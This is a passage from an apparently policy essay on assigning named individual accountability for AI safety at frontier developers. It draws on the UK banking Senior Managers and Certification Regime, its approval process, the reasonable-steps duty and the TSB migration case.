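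In September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but thinks it plausibly satisfies the Accord and praises the choice of evaluators.

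The terms he reproduces let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but OpenAI cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An evaluator with these terms can embarrass the company, which has some value, but it cannot stop a release.

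Anthropic has since undergone METR's review and paused its releases, though it could have done both without the Accord. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed the Accord, and none of them has to report what it has done since.

### The arrangements side by side

The last five rows describe the companies' 2025 frameworks. When one of those companies delays a model, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the body named in its framework caused the delay.

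| Developer | Person or body | Who appoints and removes them | Power to stop a release | Reporting line | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Policy does not specify | Both approve the risk assessment | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Pause in November 2026, which the chief executive announced |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate; Safety Advisory Group advises | Chief executive or delegate appoints the group | Chief executive or delegate decides; Board can reverse | Board's Safety and Security Committee | GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026; unclear who decided |
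| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | The company | Appropriate body must accept the safety argument | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | A leadership team | The company | Can withhold approval | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Planned owners for particular risks | The company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | The company | Make the final decision | Unclear | Unclear |
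| Amazon | Senior leaders | The company | Make the final decision | Evaluators report to them | Unclear |

### Committee or individual

Suppose OpenAI releases a model and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital network. The specialist who ran the cyber tests reported her results accurately. The advisory group read her report and recommended release with some extra safeguards, and the chief executive's delegate relied on the group. The board committee received a summary and saw no reason to intervene. By the time of the attack, the advisory group's chair had finished his term. Each of them might have acted reasonably, and each can truthfully point to somebody else, but together they may have made a decision that none of them would have made if they had expected to defend it alone.

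*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, is an example of the difficulty. Korbak, Wang and Balesni address it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because all three "hold oversight responsibility for safety". They complain that nobody left at the company can tell which contacts with outside experts are still allowed. This is their account, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, staff with a serious safety complaint shouldn't have to write to three bodies and hope that one of them takes it up.

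There is still a good case for committees. Outside directors do not depend on the chief executive for their salary and career as a safety officer does. The risks also call for different kinds of knowledge, and hardly anyone is expert in both virology and network security. A company that relies on one officer is in trouble if that person is ill, badly mistaken or too attached to the product. One person is also easier to dismiss quietly than a whole committee.

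The gain from having more reviewers depends on how they work. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing a particular fault. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, so a committee that acts when any one of them sees the fault will act about 94% of the time. A committee that acts only when a majority sees it will act about 65% of the time, barely better than one reviewer alone. If all three read the same misleading report, they will tend to miss the same things, and the advantage shrinks under either rule.

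A rule that one objection stops a release also blocks safe models. If three reviewers each wrongly object to a safe model 10% of the time, independently of one another, they will block about 27% of safe models. A company under commercial pressure will not accept that for long, which may be why the Safety Advisory Group only advises. The framework allows the group to ask for independent expert opinions but does not require it to. Such opinions should make its members less dependent on the same internal report.

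So committees seem better at finding faults and individuals better at being accountable for decisions, and a company can use both. OpenAI's framework, in which a group advises and one person decides, is fairly close to what the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted for banks. But that person can be any delegate the chief executive chooses. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendation, but promises the public only the company's reasoning. After a disastrous release, that reasoning might not show outsiders who had accepted the risk or whether the group had warned against it.

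## Writing down who is responsible for what

Under the old approval system, it was unclear which executive was responsible for what, and Parliament and the regulators addressed this mostly by requiring paperwork. A financial firm now has to decide in advance who is responsible for each part of its business, record the decision, and give the regulator a copy. The Bank of England's *Response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* quotes the Commission's reason: "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

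### How the UK regime closes gaps

The regulators start with a list of jobs. The FCA's *Senior Managers Regime* (2019), a form for firms that only the FCA regulates, lists 20 senior management functions, such as chief executive, chief risk officer, head of internal audit and money laundering reporting officer. Most firms have only some of them. One function, "other overall responsibility", covers a person who runs part of the business without holding any of the more familiar posts. Without it, a firm could put its riskiest activity under someone whose title was not on the list.

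Under the FCA's definition, a person has overall responsibility for an activity, whatever their title, if they have ultimate responsibility, under the board, for managing or supervising it. They must also be the one who briefs the board about the activity and puts decisions about it to the board.

The FCA also currently lists 21 "prescribed responsibilities", which a firm must give to senior managers however it organises itself. Many apply only to certain kinds of firm. The list includes preventing financial crime, developing the business model, and acting as the "whistleblowers' champion". A firm should usually give each responsibility to the most senior person responsible for that area.

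Several of these tasks protect the people whose job is to object. One senior manager must safeguard the independence of the risk team, and others may have to do the same for compliance and internal audit. If a chief executive sidelines the risk team, the colleague responsible for its independence has failed in a duty by letting it happen. The PRA has also asked firms to assign new and emerging risks to senior managers, in addition to the responsibilities listed in its rulebook. According to the Bank of England's *Strengthening accountability*, these requests were frequent enough that people in the industry wanted an inventory of them.

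The firm then writes one statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. Under the form's instructions, the statement must make sense without any other document, and the FCA would not usually expect more than 300 words on any one responsibility. The FCA can challenge an unclear statement when the firm applies for approval or at any time afterwards. A firm therefore cannot hide a responsibility in long detail or refer the reader to a policy that it can later change.

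The FCA can also ask a firm to add to a statement. *Statements of responsibilities* gives the example of a firm that has to fix a problem after a review, when the FCA may want one manager to take explicit responsibility for the fix. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose to build a new monitoring system, but California's SB 53 does not let the state ask which executive will be responsible for finishing it.

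Gaps are most likely where two managers' areas meet. Suppose a bank's head of lending and its head of technology divide responsibility for a model that approves loans. Her statement covers the lending criteria and his covers the software, but neither mentions checking the model's decisions after launch. The FCA's guidance is to assume that both are jointly responsible for the check. This gives managers a reason to look for gaps, because a task that nobody has claimed may turn out to be theirs. The guidance is not binding, so either of them could still contest the assumption. If they had shared the whole responsibility instead of dividing it, each would be individually responsible for all of it.

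Banks, most insurers and the largest of the other firms must also keep a management responsibilities map. It shows, for the whole firm, who the directors and senior managers are, what each of them does, who reports to whom, and which decisions the board keeps for itself. According to the FCA's *Senior managers and certification regime*, it should include a checklist confirming that somebody holds each prescribed responsibility, or explaining why nobody does. For a small and simple firm, a single sheet of paper may be enough.

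The map must also show how the firm fits into its wider group. That would be useful at OpenAI, where an American and an Irish company have separate legal duties. A map would have to show who elsewhere in the group provides the Irish company's management and the reporting lines between them.

Finally, these firms must take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information that manager could reasonably expect to need, including unresolved possible breaches and concerns that a regulator has raised. The FCA wants the material to contain judgement and opinion as well as facts, and to assess what to deal with first. A new manager who has received it cannot easily claim not to have known about an old problem.

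Frontier developers change their safety leaders too, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Outsiders cannot check what the outgoing officer told the new one about unfinished problems.

### Why the paperwork matters after a failure

Before a regulator can sanction a manager under the duty of responsibility, it must establish that the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened. The statement and the map mainly help the regulator establish this.

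The FCA (2017) put the statement of responsibilities first in its list of things to consider when deciding whether a manager was responsible for an area. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* confirms that the regulator will also look at the map. Without these documents, the head of lending can say that the loan model failed because of the software, and the head of technology can say that it failed because of the lending criteria. The regulator then has to reconstruct their jobs from emails and the memories of people who have reason to avoid blame. If the firm filed clear statements, a manager trying to shift the blame would have to contradict a document that the firm wrote before anyone knew what would go wrong.

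The FCA considers the full circumstances, not just the documents, so a manager who really ran an area should not escape responsibility because the statement left it out. A manager can also dispute that the firm broke a rule, because a tribunal's finding against the firm does not bind a manager who took no part in that case.

A firm can also keep perfect documents and still use poor judgement. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that companies and officials followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. Kierans and colleagues conclude that AI developers should document how they weighed a risk and why they accepted it. These records would complement a map of responsibilities, which identifies the person to ask but doesn't include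 their reasons.

British firms also complain about the burden of keeping statements up to date. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government reports that firms were updating them for temporary delegations and small changes in reporting lines. It intends to repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements, which will require an Act of Parliament, and leave the subject to the regulators' own rules. Most respondents to its consultation agreed, but some warned that the statutory requirements help stop firms from diluting responsibilities.

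The FCA has already relaxed its rules in *PS26/6* (2026). Since 24 April 2026, a firm has had to revise its own copy of a statement immediately after a significant change, but may send revisions to the FCA once every six months. If the firm reverses the change within that period, it does not have to send that revision. This schedule is probably reasonable for a bank, where senior jobs change slowly, but it would suit a frontier developer badly. Safety policies there can change several times in six months, and responsibility for a model could move from one executive to another and back before the regulator heard about it.

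### What AI rules require

Among the AI rules now in force in Europe and the United States, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to this system. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to allocate responsibility for "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They have to cover four kinds of work:

- overseeing how the company manages the risk
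- managing the risk itself, including the response to serious incidents
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage it
- giving the board, or a similar independent body, assurance that the process works

A company can satisfy this commitment by following an arrangement set out in the code. A board committee is responsible for oversight. The executives who run research or product development manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance. The company also promises to give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

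Banks separate business and risk in much the same way. Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's RSO while he was its chief science officer. A company in which one person both ran research and monitored its risks could not rely on this separation, and would have to persuade the Commission that some other allocation of responsibilities was suitable.

The code refers to posts and committees, and a signatory does not have to name the people who fill them. A signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and must describe how it decided to go ahead with each model. The AI Office therefore does not necessarily learn who made a company's decisions, though it can learn a good deal about how the company makes them.

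Companies face the consequences. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer may ignore the code and show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model. The code sets no penalty for an executive who neglects a responsibility the company gave them.

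California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to designate senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol. Every year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general. A signature is useful because the signer will usually want to know whether the statement is true. But legislators removed the threat of prosecution for perjury before passing the bill, and the remaining penalties applied to the developer. Newsom mainly objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, so his veto is not much evidence against naming officers.

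SB 53, which California passed the following year, has neither requirement, and New York dropped its own naming clause from the final RAISE Act. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that breaks SB 53. A company subject to both laws can comply without giving either state the name of anyone responsible for safety.

China appears to go further on naming. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and name a person responsible for algorithm security. The penalties in these rules fall mainly on the provider, but China's general cybersecurity law also allows fines for the individuals directly in charge. The naming requirement grew out of concern about online content and public opinion. It is unclear how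 much authority the named person has inside a company, or whether officials have ever held one to account for a dangerous model.

### A statement for a safety executive

The British form is easy to adapt. The following statement is for an invented executive, Helen Marsh, at an invented developer, Northgate AI.

> **Statement of responsibilities: Helen Marsh, Chief Model Safety Officer**
>
> This statement is in force from 1 February 2027. Helen Marsh has overall responsibility, under the board, for the safety of Northgate's frontier models from the start of training until the company withdraws them. She reports to the chief executive and briefs the board's safety committee directly.
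>
> 1. *Training runs.* She decides whether the safeguards for a frontier training run are adequate. No run may start, or restart after a safety stop, without her written approval.
> 2. *Internal use.* She decides which unreleased models employees and automated agents may use, and what access those models have to code, networks and customer data.
> 3. *Testing by contractors.* She approves the scope of every outside test and the controls that keep the model away from real systems. She shares this responsibility with Daniel Osei, Chief Information Security Officer.
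> 4. *Release.* She approves or refuses each release in writing, including releases to selected customers, and records any dissent among her staff. Only the full board can overrule a refusal.
> 5. *Incident reporting.* She maintains a system that brings warnings from staff and contractors to her within one day. She decides whether an event is reportable and sends the report within the legal deadline.
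>
> Daniel Osei alone is responsible for protecting model weights from theft.

The verbs matter most here. If Marsh "oversaw" releases, she could say after a disaster that she had watched the process and somebody else had decided. Because she "approves or refuses" them, her decision will be recorded in a document with her name on it. She and Osei share responsibility for testing by contractors, so neither can escape blame by showing that the fault was in the other's part of the work.

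The line on incident reporting has to be precise because the deadlines are short. Under the EU code, a signatory has two days to report that its model has led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. That is too little time to find the right engineers and also settle who should report. If Northgate's engineers took two months to understand a warning, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face incident came to light, somebody could ask Marsh what system she had for hearing about such warnings and why it had not worked.

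The published frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI cover parts of the same ground:

| Line of the statement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | RSO approves decisions to develop models | Chief executive or delegate decides |
| Internal use | RSO approves deployment; the next Risk Report reviews some decisions afterwards | Safety review first; no named approver |
| Testing by contractors | RSO reviews major contracts; nobody named for the safety of the tests | Nobody named |
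| Release | Chief executive and RSO approve the risk assessment | Chief executive or delegate decides |
| Incident reporting | RSO receives reports of policy breaches; nobody named for reports to the authorities | Two group companies are responsible for legal compliance; no person named |

Both developers assign responsibility for the release decision most clearly, presumably because it is the decision the public notices. Responsibility is least clear for testing by contractors and reports to the authorities. Both involve other organisations, so a company's staff could assume that somebody outside their team was dealing with the problem.

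Anthropic and OpenAI may well have assigned every responsibility in internal documents. An organisation that trains a model on thousands of chips must have some idea of who can stop the run. But a document that nobody else holds is easy to reinterpret after an accident, and outsiders cannot check whether two executives' descriptions leave a responsibility that neither covers.

If Northgate wrote a statement only for Marsh, she would be responsible for every safety failure, including those that began when the head of research demanded a faster schedule. She would be convenient to dismiss, and the colleagues who created the risk would have less reason to worry about it. The British regulators avoided this by making the manager of each business area responsible for the AI used in it. For a similar reason, the EU code makes the heads of research and product manage the risks from their own work.

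Northgate therefore needs a statement for its head of research too. She would be responsible for designing runs that Marsh can safely approve, for giving the safety team enough time and computing power to test the model, and for stopping a run when a test fails. The chief executive's statement would cover disputes between the two of them and make him responsible for protecting the independence of Marsh's team.

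## Regulator approval before taking the post

Northgate could put Helen Marsh in charge of model safety the day after writing her a clear statement of responsibilities. A British bank could not appoint a chief risk officer that way, because the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the FCA or the PRA to first approve the person for that job at that firm. According to the Act's test, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, this applies to jobs where the person is responsible for managing a part of the firm's regulated business that involves, or possibly involves, a risk of serious consequences. The head of safety at a frontier developer would easily meet a similar test.

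### How an application works

According to the FCA Handbook, the Act requires a firm to satisfy itself that a candidate is fit and proper before applying for approval. The firm looks at the candidate's qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics, collects references from previous employers and, for an outside candidate, obtains a criminal record check.

The firm then files a form, pays a fee and sends its evidence, including the statement of responsibilities. The regulator may approve the candidate only if it is also satisfied. The FCA's *Enabling business preventing harm* lists the qualities the regulator needs to see: honesty, integrity, good reputation, competence, capability and financial ability. The financial check is mostly a search for unpaid court debts and bankruptcies.

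An FCA case officer decides how closely to examine each application. According to the FCA's *How we assess senior management function applications*, an application from a small firm with a clean record may get a fairly light check. An application for a newcomer to finance may also get one if the firm explains why the person can do the job and how it will train them. The FCA looks more closely at candidates who held a senior post at a firm with a poor regulatory history, or whose past misconduct the applying firm has not properly explained.

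The FCA looks most closely at applications from firms that could do significant harm if badly run, and at those that raise doubts it cannot resolve from the documents. At large listed firms, it is likely to interview candidates for chief executive, chief risk officer, head of compliance, chair and senior independent director. It tells candidates the topics in advance. They must understand the job and their legal duties, and explain how their experience prepares them for both. The interview panel can call a candidate back or ask a new panel for a second opinion.

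The regulator has three months to decide, but it can pause that period while it waits for information or an interview. It can approve the candidate, approve them with conditions or for a limited time, or refuse. If it refuses, it must send its reasons to the firm and the candidate, and it publishes a record of the decision. The firm can withdraw the application before the regulator decides if the candidate agrees. A candidate who wants a decision can ask the FCA to continue without the firm, though a favourable decision covers only the job the firm originally offered.

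Either regulator can later withdraw approval from someone who is no longer fit and proper, and can separately ban a person from the industry.

### Almost nobody is refused

In 2024–25, according to HM Treasury, the FCA approved 5,264 applications and the PRA 1,130. The latest figures on speed come from the FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* and the PRA's *Authorisations Performance Report 2026/27*:

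| Regulator and period | Cases closed | Closed within two months | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, January to March 2026 | 1,334 | 98.1% | About three weeks |
| PRA, March to May 2026 | 313 | 98% | 29 days |

The two medians aren't quite comparable, because the FCA counts every calendar day and the PRA leaves out days when the clock is stopped. The FCA has become much faster. Financial Institutions News (2025) gave its median for April to June 2025 as 38 days.

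The PRA closed 1,250 senior manager cases in the year to February 2026 and refused none of them, according to RegAlert's copy of the *PRA Authorisations Performance Report 2025/26 Q4* (2026). Firms withdrew 31, or about one in 40. The FCA is somewhat stricter. Financial Institutions News' *FCA reports on secondary objective progress* (2024) records more than 6,000 approvals in 2023/24 and about 500 applications withdrawn, rejected or refused, or roughly one in 13.

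A sceptic could conclude that the PRA approves nearly everybody. A defender could answer that firms don't put forward people they expect to fail, and that they withdraw applications that are going badly before a refusal becomes public. Both explanations fit the published figures, which do not include the reasons for withdrawals. Comparing approved managers with similar managers whom nobody vetted would settle the question, but that is hard to do in a country where every firm has to apply.

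An AI regulator that approved 98% of candidates would not necessarily be failing. The approval process would probably catch few bad appointments directly. Most of its effect, if it has any, would come earlier, by discouraging companies from nominating people the regulator might reject.

### Britain is narrowing the requirement

The government wants to cut the legal deadline from three months to two, and both regulators already work to the shorter one voluntarily. On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed replacing approval with notification for some roles. The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains that the firm would do all the checks itself and then tell the regulator whom it had appointed. A notified manager would owe the same duties as an approved one. The regulators could still insist on approval in exceptional cases, such as when they have serious concerns about how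 a firm is run.

Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) puts the expected fall in applications to the PRA at about 43%. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes need an Act of Parliament that has not yet passed.

Chief executives, finance chiefs, chief risk officers and chairs would still need regulator approval, as would the head of operations, because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents. At larger firms, the head of internal audit and the chair of the board's risk committee would no longer need approval, and the firm would only have to notify the regulator. By this logic, an AI developer's safety officer would need approval, as a chief risk officer does, while the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would only require notification.

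When HM Treasury consulted on the idea, most respondents supported it, but a minority worried that the regulator's objectivity would be lost and that pressure from inside the firm, for example from a group's headquarters, could lead to unsuitable appointments. That worry applies more strongly to a frontier developer, where a few founders may control the company and know every candidate personally.

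### From self-designation to approval

Regulators elsewhere take various positions between Anthropic's approach and the British one. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* notes that other jurisdictions have borrowed parts of the UK regime but none has copied all of it.

- **Self-designation.** A developer such as Anthropic picks its own officer, and no authority has to know who it is.
- **Guidelines.** Singapore's financial regulator expects firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. The guidelines themselves do not require its approval for those people, though other laws do for some top posts.
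- **Notification.** Hong Kong's securities regulator makes licensed firms name a "manager-in-charge" for each core function, such as compliance, and report who they are. Some of these managers need approval under separate licensing rules.
- **Registration.** An Australian bank must register its "accountable persons" with the regulators. The bank remains the judge of whether they are suitable.
- **Approval.** In the UK, the regulator makes its own judgement before the person starts.

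Notification or registration at least lets a regulator know whom to call after an accident. Requiring approval also lets the regulator object to a candidate before they take the post.

Aviation rules offer a useful variation, requiring an airline in the UK or the EU to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that all its activities are properly funded and meet the safety rules. This requirement addresses a weakness that an interview would not reveal. A safety officer may be honest, brilliant and brave, but if she has to ask the head of research for computing time to run her tests, the head of research has considerable control over what she finds.

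### What approval would test in an AI safety officer

If Northgate had to apply for approval before appointing Marsh, the regulator could use much of the British process unchanged, since honesty means the same thing in a laboratory as in a bank. It would need to rethink other parts.

*Technical competence.* Marsh has to notice when a reassuring result is worthless, but she does not have to be Northgate's best machine learning researcher. An interviewer could ask how she would find out that her testers had failed to get the best performance from a model, a shortfall Anthropic reported in 2024. The interviewer could also ask what evidence would make her refuse a release, and when she has stopped something her colleagues wanted. Even an interviewer who could not train a model would learn something from vague answers.

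Banking has fairly strict rules on independence, which for an AI safety officer would mean independence from the people building the models. In larger UK banks, the head of risk must be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for the risk function, and that function must be separate from the business it monitors. The bank cannot remove the head of risk without the approval of the non-executive side of the board. Smaller banks may give the job to another senior person if there is no conflict of interest.

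Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of either protection, and the company has had a chief science officer as its Responsible Scaling Officer. There is a decent argument for combining the roles, because the person running the research knows what is about to happen and where the models behave strangely, and a separate officer may hear about both too late. But the research chief is also the person most likely to believe that the next training run is fine, because he designed it or approved the design. When tests and training compete for the same chips, he would have to choose between the needs of his two jobs. A regulator could approve such a person on condition that he handed over the research role within, say, six months.

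Interviews alone can't establish independence. Marsh might be fearless and still give way if the chief executive sets her pay and can dismiss her at short notice. A regulator would have to examine the post as well as the person, and refuse approval if the post is badly designed, even for a good candidate.

*Large shareholdings.* The British financial check is meant to identify people who have too little money, while a frontier developer's safety officer may have too much money in the company's shares. Suppose Marsh owns 0.5% of Northgate, which is worth $200 billion, so her stake is worth $1 billion. She thinks a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company, and that a three-month delay to fix the problem would cut its value by 2%.

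- If she releases the model now, she loses 1% × $1 billion = $10 million on average.
- If she delays, she loses 2% × $1 billion = $20 million.

Owning shares in the developer gives a safety officer some reason to avoid disaster, as defenders of employee ownership point out. But that reason is too weak, because the shares can only fall to zero, however many people the disaster kills. Most people in her position would think about the deaths as well as their shares, but the regulator can't tell in advance who will.

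Marsh could sell her shares before starting, or the company could pay her a fixed sum that she receives only after several years. A blind trust would not help, since everybody would know what was in it. Founders are a harder case. A founder of Anthropic who became safety officer could sell his ordinary shares and still take part in controlling the company he was supposed to check, because of its special voting share. A regulator might reasonably bar founders from the post, but it would then lose the officer a chief executive finds hardest to ignore.

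### Objections and replies

Few people are qualified for these posts, and most of them already work for a handful of developers and own shares in one. A strict regulator could leave posts empty or fill them with people chosen mainly because they have no conflicts of interest. This problem is real but smaller than it looks, because each company would need approval for only a few posts and regulators can be flexible about background. The FCA, for example, accepts newcomers with a good training plan. A&O Shearman's *UK SMCR Overhaul* (2025) describes a PRA proposal to take account of approvals in countries with similar regimes, which would matter for AI companies that operate in several countries. A regulator could also give time-limited approval to a candidate with one serious gap.

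The regulator would also know less about machine learning than the applicant. Financial regulators have the same problem with complex trading businesses, and they handled it badly before 2008. An AI regulator could put outside specialists on its interview panels, though many of them would be former colleagues of the candidate or hope to work for the company. So I expect the technical part of the test to be the weakest. Checking a candidate's record, conflicts of interest and authority requires much less knowledge of machine learning.

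Companies worry most about delay, but the British figures suggest that approval need only take three to five weeks, which is tolerable for a planned appointment. Sudden departures are harder to handle. A British firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager can let somebody cover the job without approval. The National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) explains that since April 2026 the firm has had 12 weeks to submit an application, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides. Previously, the firm needed a decision within the 12 weeks. Since the regulator has three months to decide, an unvetted stand-in could do the job for almost six months. The October proposals would extend the 12 weeks to 18. A frontier developer can release several models in that time, so an AI regime would do better to have each company get a deputy approved in advance.

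People may also mistake approval of a safety officer for approval of the company's models, for example if the company advertises its officer as "government-approved". The Parliamentary Commission made a similar complaint about the old British system. A regulator may also be slow to act against someone it has vouched for. Clear wording on a public register would help with the first problem, but only continued supervision would help with the second. A government that could not afford that supervision would probably be better off requiring only notification, which does not imply that the regulator has judged the officer suitable.

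Political interference is the most serious objection. A government that wanted faster progress could reject a cautious candidate, or delay the nominee of a company it had quarrelled with. British law gives some protection, because a refusal must rest on the fit and proper test, the regulator must give its reasons, and the firm or the candidate can take the case to an independent tribunal. But hardly any cases get that far. If an official privately tells a company that its candidate will struggle, the company may withdraw the application, leaving no published reasons and no decision to appeal. The PRA publishes its number of withdrawals. An AI regulator could also let candidates who withdrew publish the officials' concerns, which would make a political objection harder to hide.

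## The "reasonable steps" test

In Britain, once a regulator has approved a senior manager, it judges her conduct in the job by whether she took reasonable steps. She can meet this standard even if a disaster happens under her management, but good intentions alone are not enough.

### What the regulator has to prove

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives the FCA three grounds for finding an individual guilty of misconduct. The person may have broken one of the regulators' conduct rules. She may have been "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm, in which case the FCA has to show what she knew. Or she may have failed in the duty of responsibility, which applies only to senior managers. The PRA has matching powers.

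To establish a failure in the duty of responsibility, a regulator must prove four things:

1. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the firm broke it.
4. The manager did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing.

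The regulator does not have to prove that the manager knew about the problem. She can be liable if a competent person in her job would have found out, so she cannot excuse herself, as many senior bankers did after 2008, by saying she did not know. The duty also covers continuing breaches, so a manager who discovers an old one has to act to end it.

What is reasonable depends on the job. The chair of a bank's risk committee doesn't have to read server logs, but the head of technology should make sure that someone does. The test is still stricter than the oversight duty of directors in Delaware, who are liable only if they fail in bad faith.

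The regulator cannot use the duty against a manager, however careless, unless the firm has broken a rule. A similar duty for AI executives would achieve little until the law contained rules that a developer could break.

### Why the burden of proof moved

Under the 2013 law, as the Commission on Banking Standards had proposed, the manager would have had to prove that she had taken reasonable steps. Parliament changed this in 2016, before any regulator had used the power. According to Better Regulation's copy of the amending Act, the definition of misconduct now includes the manager's failure to take reasonable steps, so the regulator has to prove that failure as well.

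The same Act extended the regime from banks to the rest of the financial industry, which is the most likely reason for the change. Parliament had designed the original rule for people who ran very large banks. After the extension, it would also have applied to the owner of a two-person mortgage brokerage, who would have needed years of paperwork to prove she had done her job properly. The change could also be defended as fairer, since a ban can end a career and an accuser normally has to prove the accusation.

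The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose Helen Marsh says she phoned Northgate's head of infrastructure in June and told him to investigate strange network traffic. He doesn't remember the call, and neither made a note. Marsh would probably lose under the 2013 version, but under the current one the regulator would have to show that the call probably never happened.

This gives managers a slightly perverse reason to write less down. The effect is limited, because a missing note makes a manager's story harder to believe, and good decision records are the best evidence in her favour. But an AI regulator would often be investigating companies where people make decisions quickly and in chat messages, so it would probably lose some cases it would have won under the original rule.

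### What counts as reasonable

Under the FCA's guidance, reasonable steps are those a competent senior manager would have taken at that time, in that job and in all the circumstances. Both regulators have published factors they consider.

A manager may delegate a task if delegating it is sensible. She must choose someone with the skill, seniority and time to do it, and then keep checking the work. She must also understand the subject well enough to notice if the answers she gets stop making sense.

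The FCA expects more of a manager once she knows or ought to know about a possible breach, and it looks at whether she dealt with it properly and in good time. It also considers whether reporting lines were clear to staff and worked in practice, so a manager who heard nothing may have to explain why nobody told her.

The PRA also considers whether the manager made sure that her area, and the people who check it, had enough resources. If she does not control the budget, the sensible course is to ask for what she needs, explain the risk of going without it, and take the matter to the board if she is refused.

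Regulators expect a manager to ask for adequate reports, question what they contain, and get independent expert advice when a subject is beyond her knowledge.

Suppose the head of lending sees approvals by his bank's AI loan model jump by half in one month, although the applicants look much the same. He asks why, has someone outside the model team check a sample, and caps the number of loans until he gets an answer. He has probably met the standard, even if the model turns out to have made bad loans. He probably wouldn't have met it if he had only forwarded the report to the head of technology and asked for thoughts.

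### The conduct rules

The duty of responsibility applies after the firm has broken a rule. The conduct rules apply to individuals directly. Under *Conduct of approved persons and others*, a part of the 2000 Act, a firm must tell its staff which of these rules apply to them. The FCA's basic set covers most people in the firm:

1. Act with integrity.
2. Act with due skill, care and diligence.
3. Be open and cooperative with the regulators.
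4. Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly.
5. Observe proper standards of market conduct.
6. Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies.

Senior managers have four more duties. They must take reasonable steps to make sure that their part of the business is under effective control, that it complies with regulatory requirements, and that they delegate to suitable people and oversee them. They must also disclose any information the regulators would reasonably expect to receive.

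The last of these rules requires senior managers to work out what the FCA would want to know and disclose it without being asked, whereas a junior employee has usually done enough by answering the FCA's questions honestly.

The FCA can act against an individual without acting against the firm. *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* gives the example of a firm that can show it took all reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The FCA also describes disciplining individuals as one of its key tools for deterring breaches.

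### The TSB computer migration

The clearest British example of the standard at work is a computer migration at TSB, a mid-sized bank. TSB still depended on systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds, and its new owner, the Spanish group Sabadell, wanted it on a platform of its own. When TSB switched in April 2018, many customers immediately had trouble using their accounts. According to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*, the failures affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress.

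Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, held the catch-all "other overall responsibility" function (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2023). According to the Bank of England, he was responsible for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and in particular for its relationship with the supplier at the centre of the migration. That supplier was an IT company in Sabadell's own group.

Abarca relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready to run the new platform, although the supplier had a strong interest in the project going ahead. The PRA accepted that he could outsource the work but thought he should have checked the supplier much more thoroughly. City AM's *TSB Bank's ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle* reports the PRA's finding that he did not make sure TSB had enough assurance from the supplier before the bank went ahead. TSB's board in turn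 relied on Abarca, and the PRA found that he should not have assured it in the way he did, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*.

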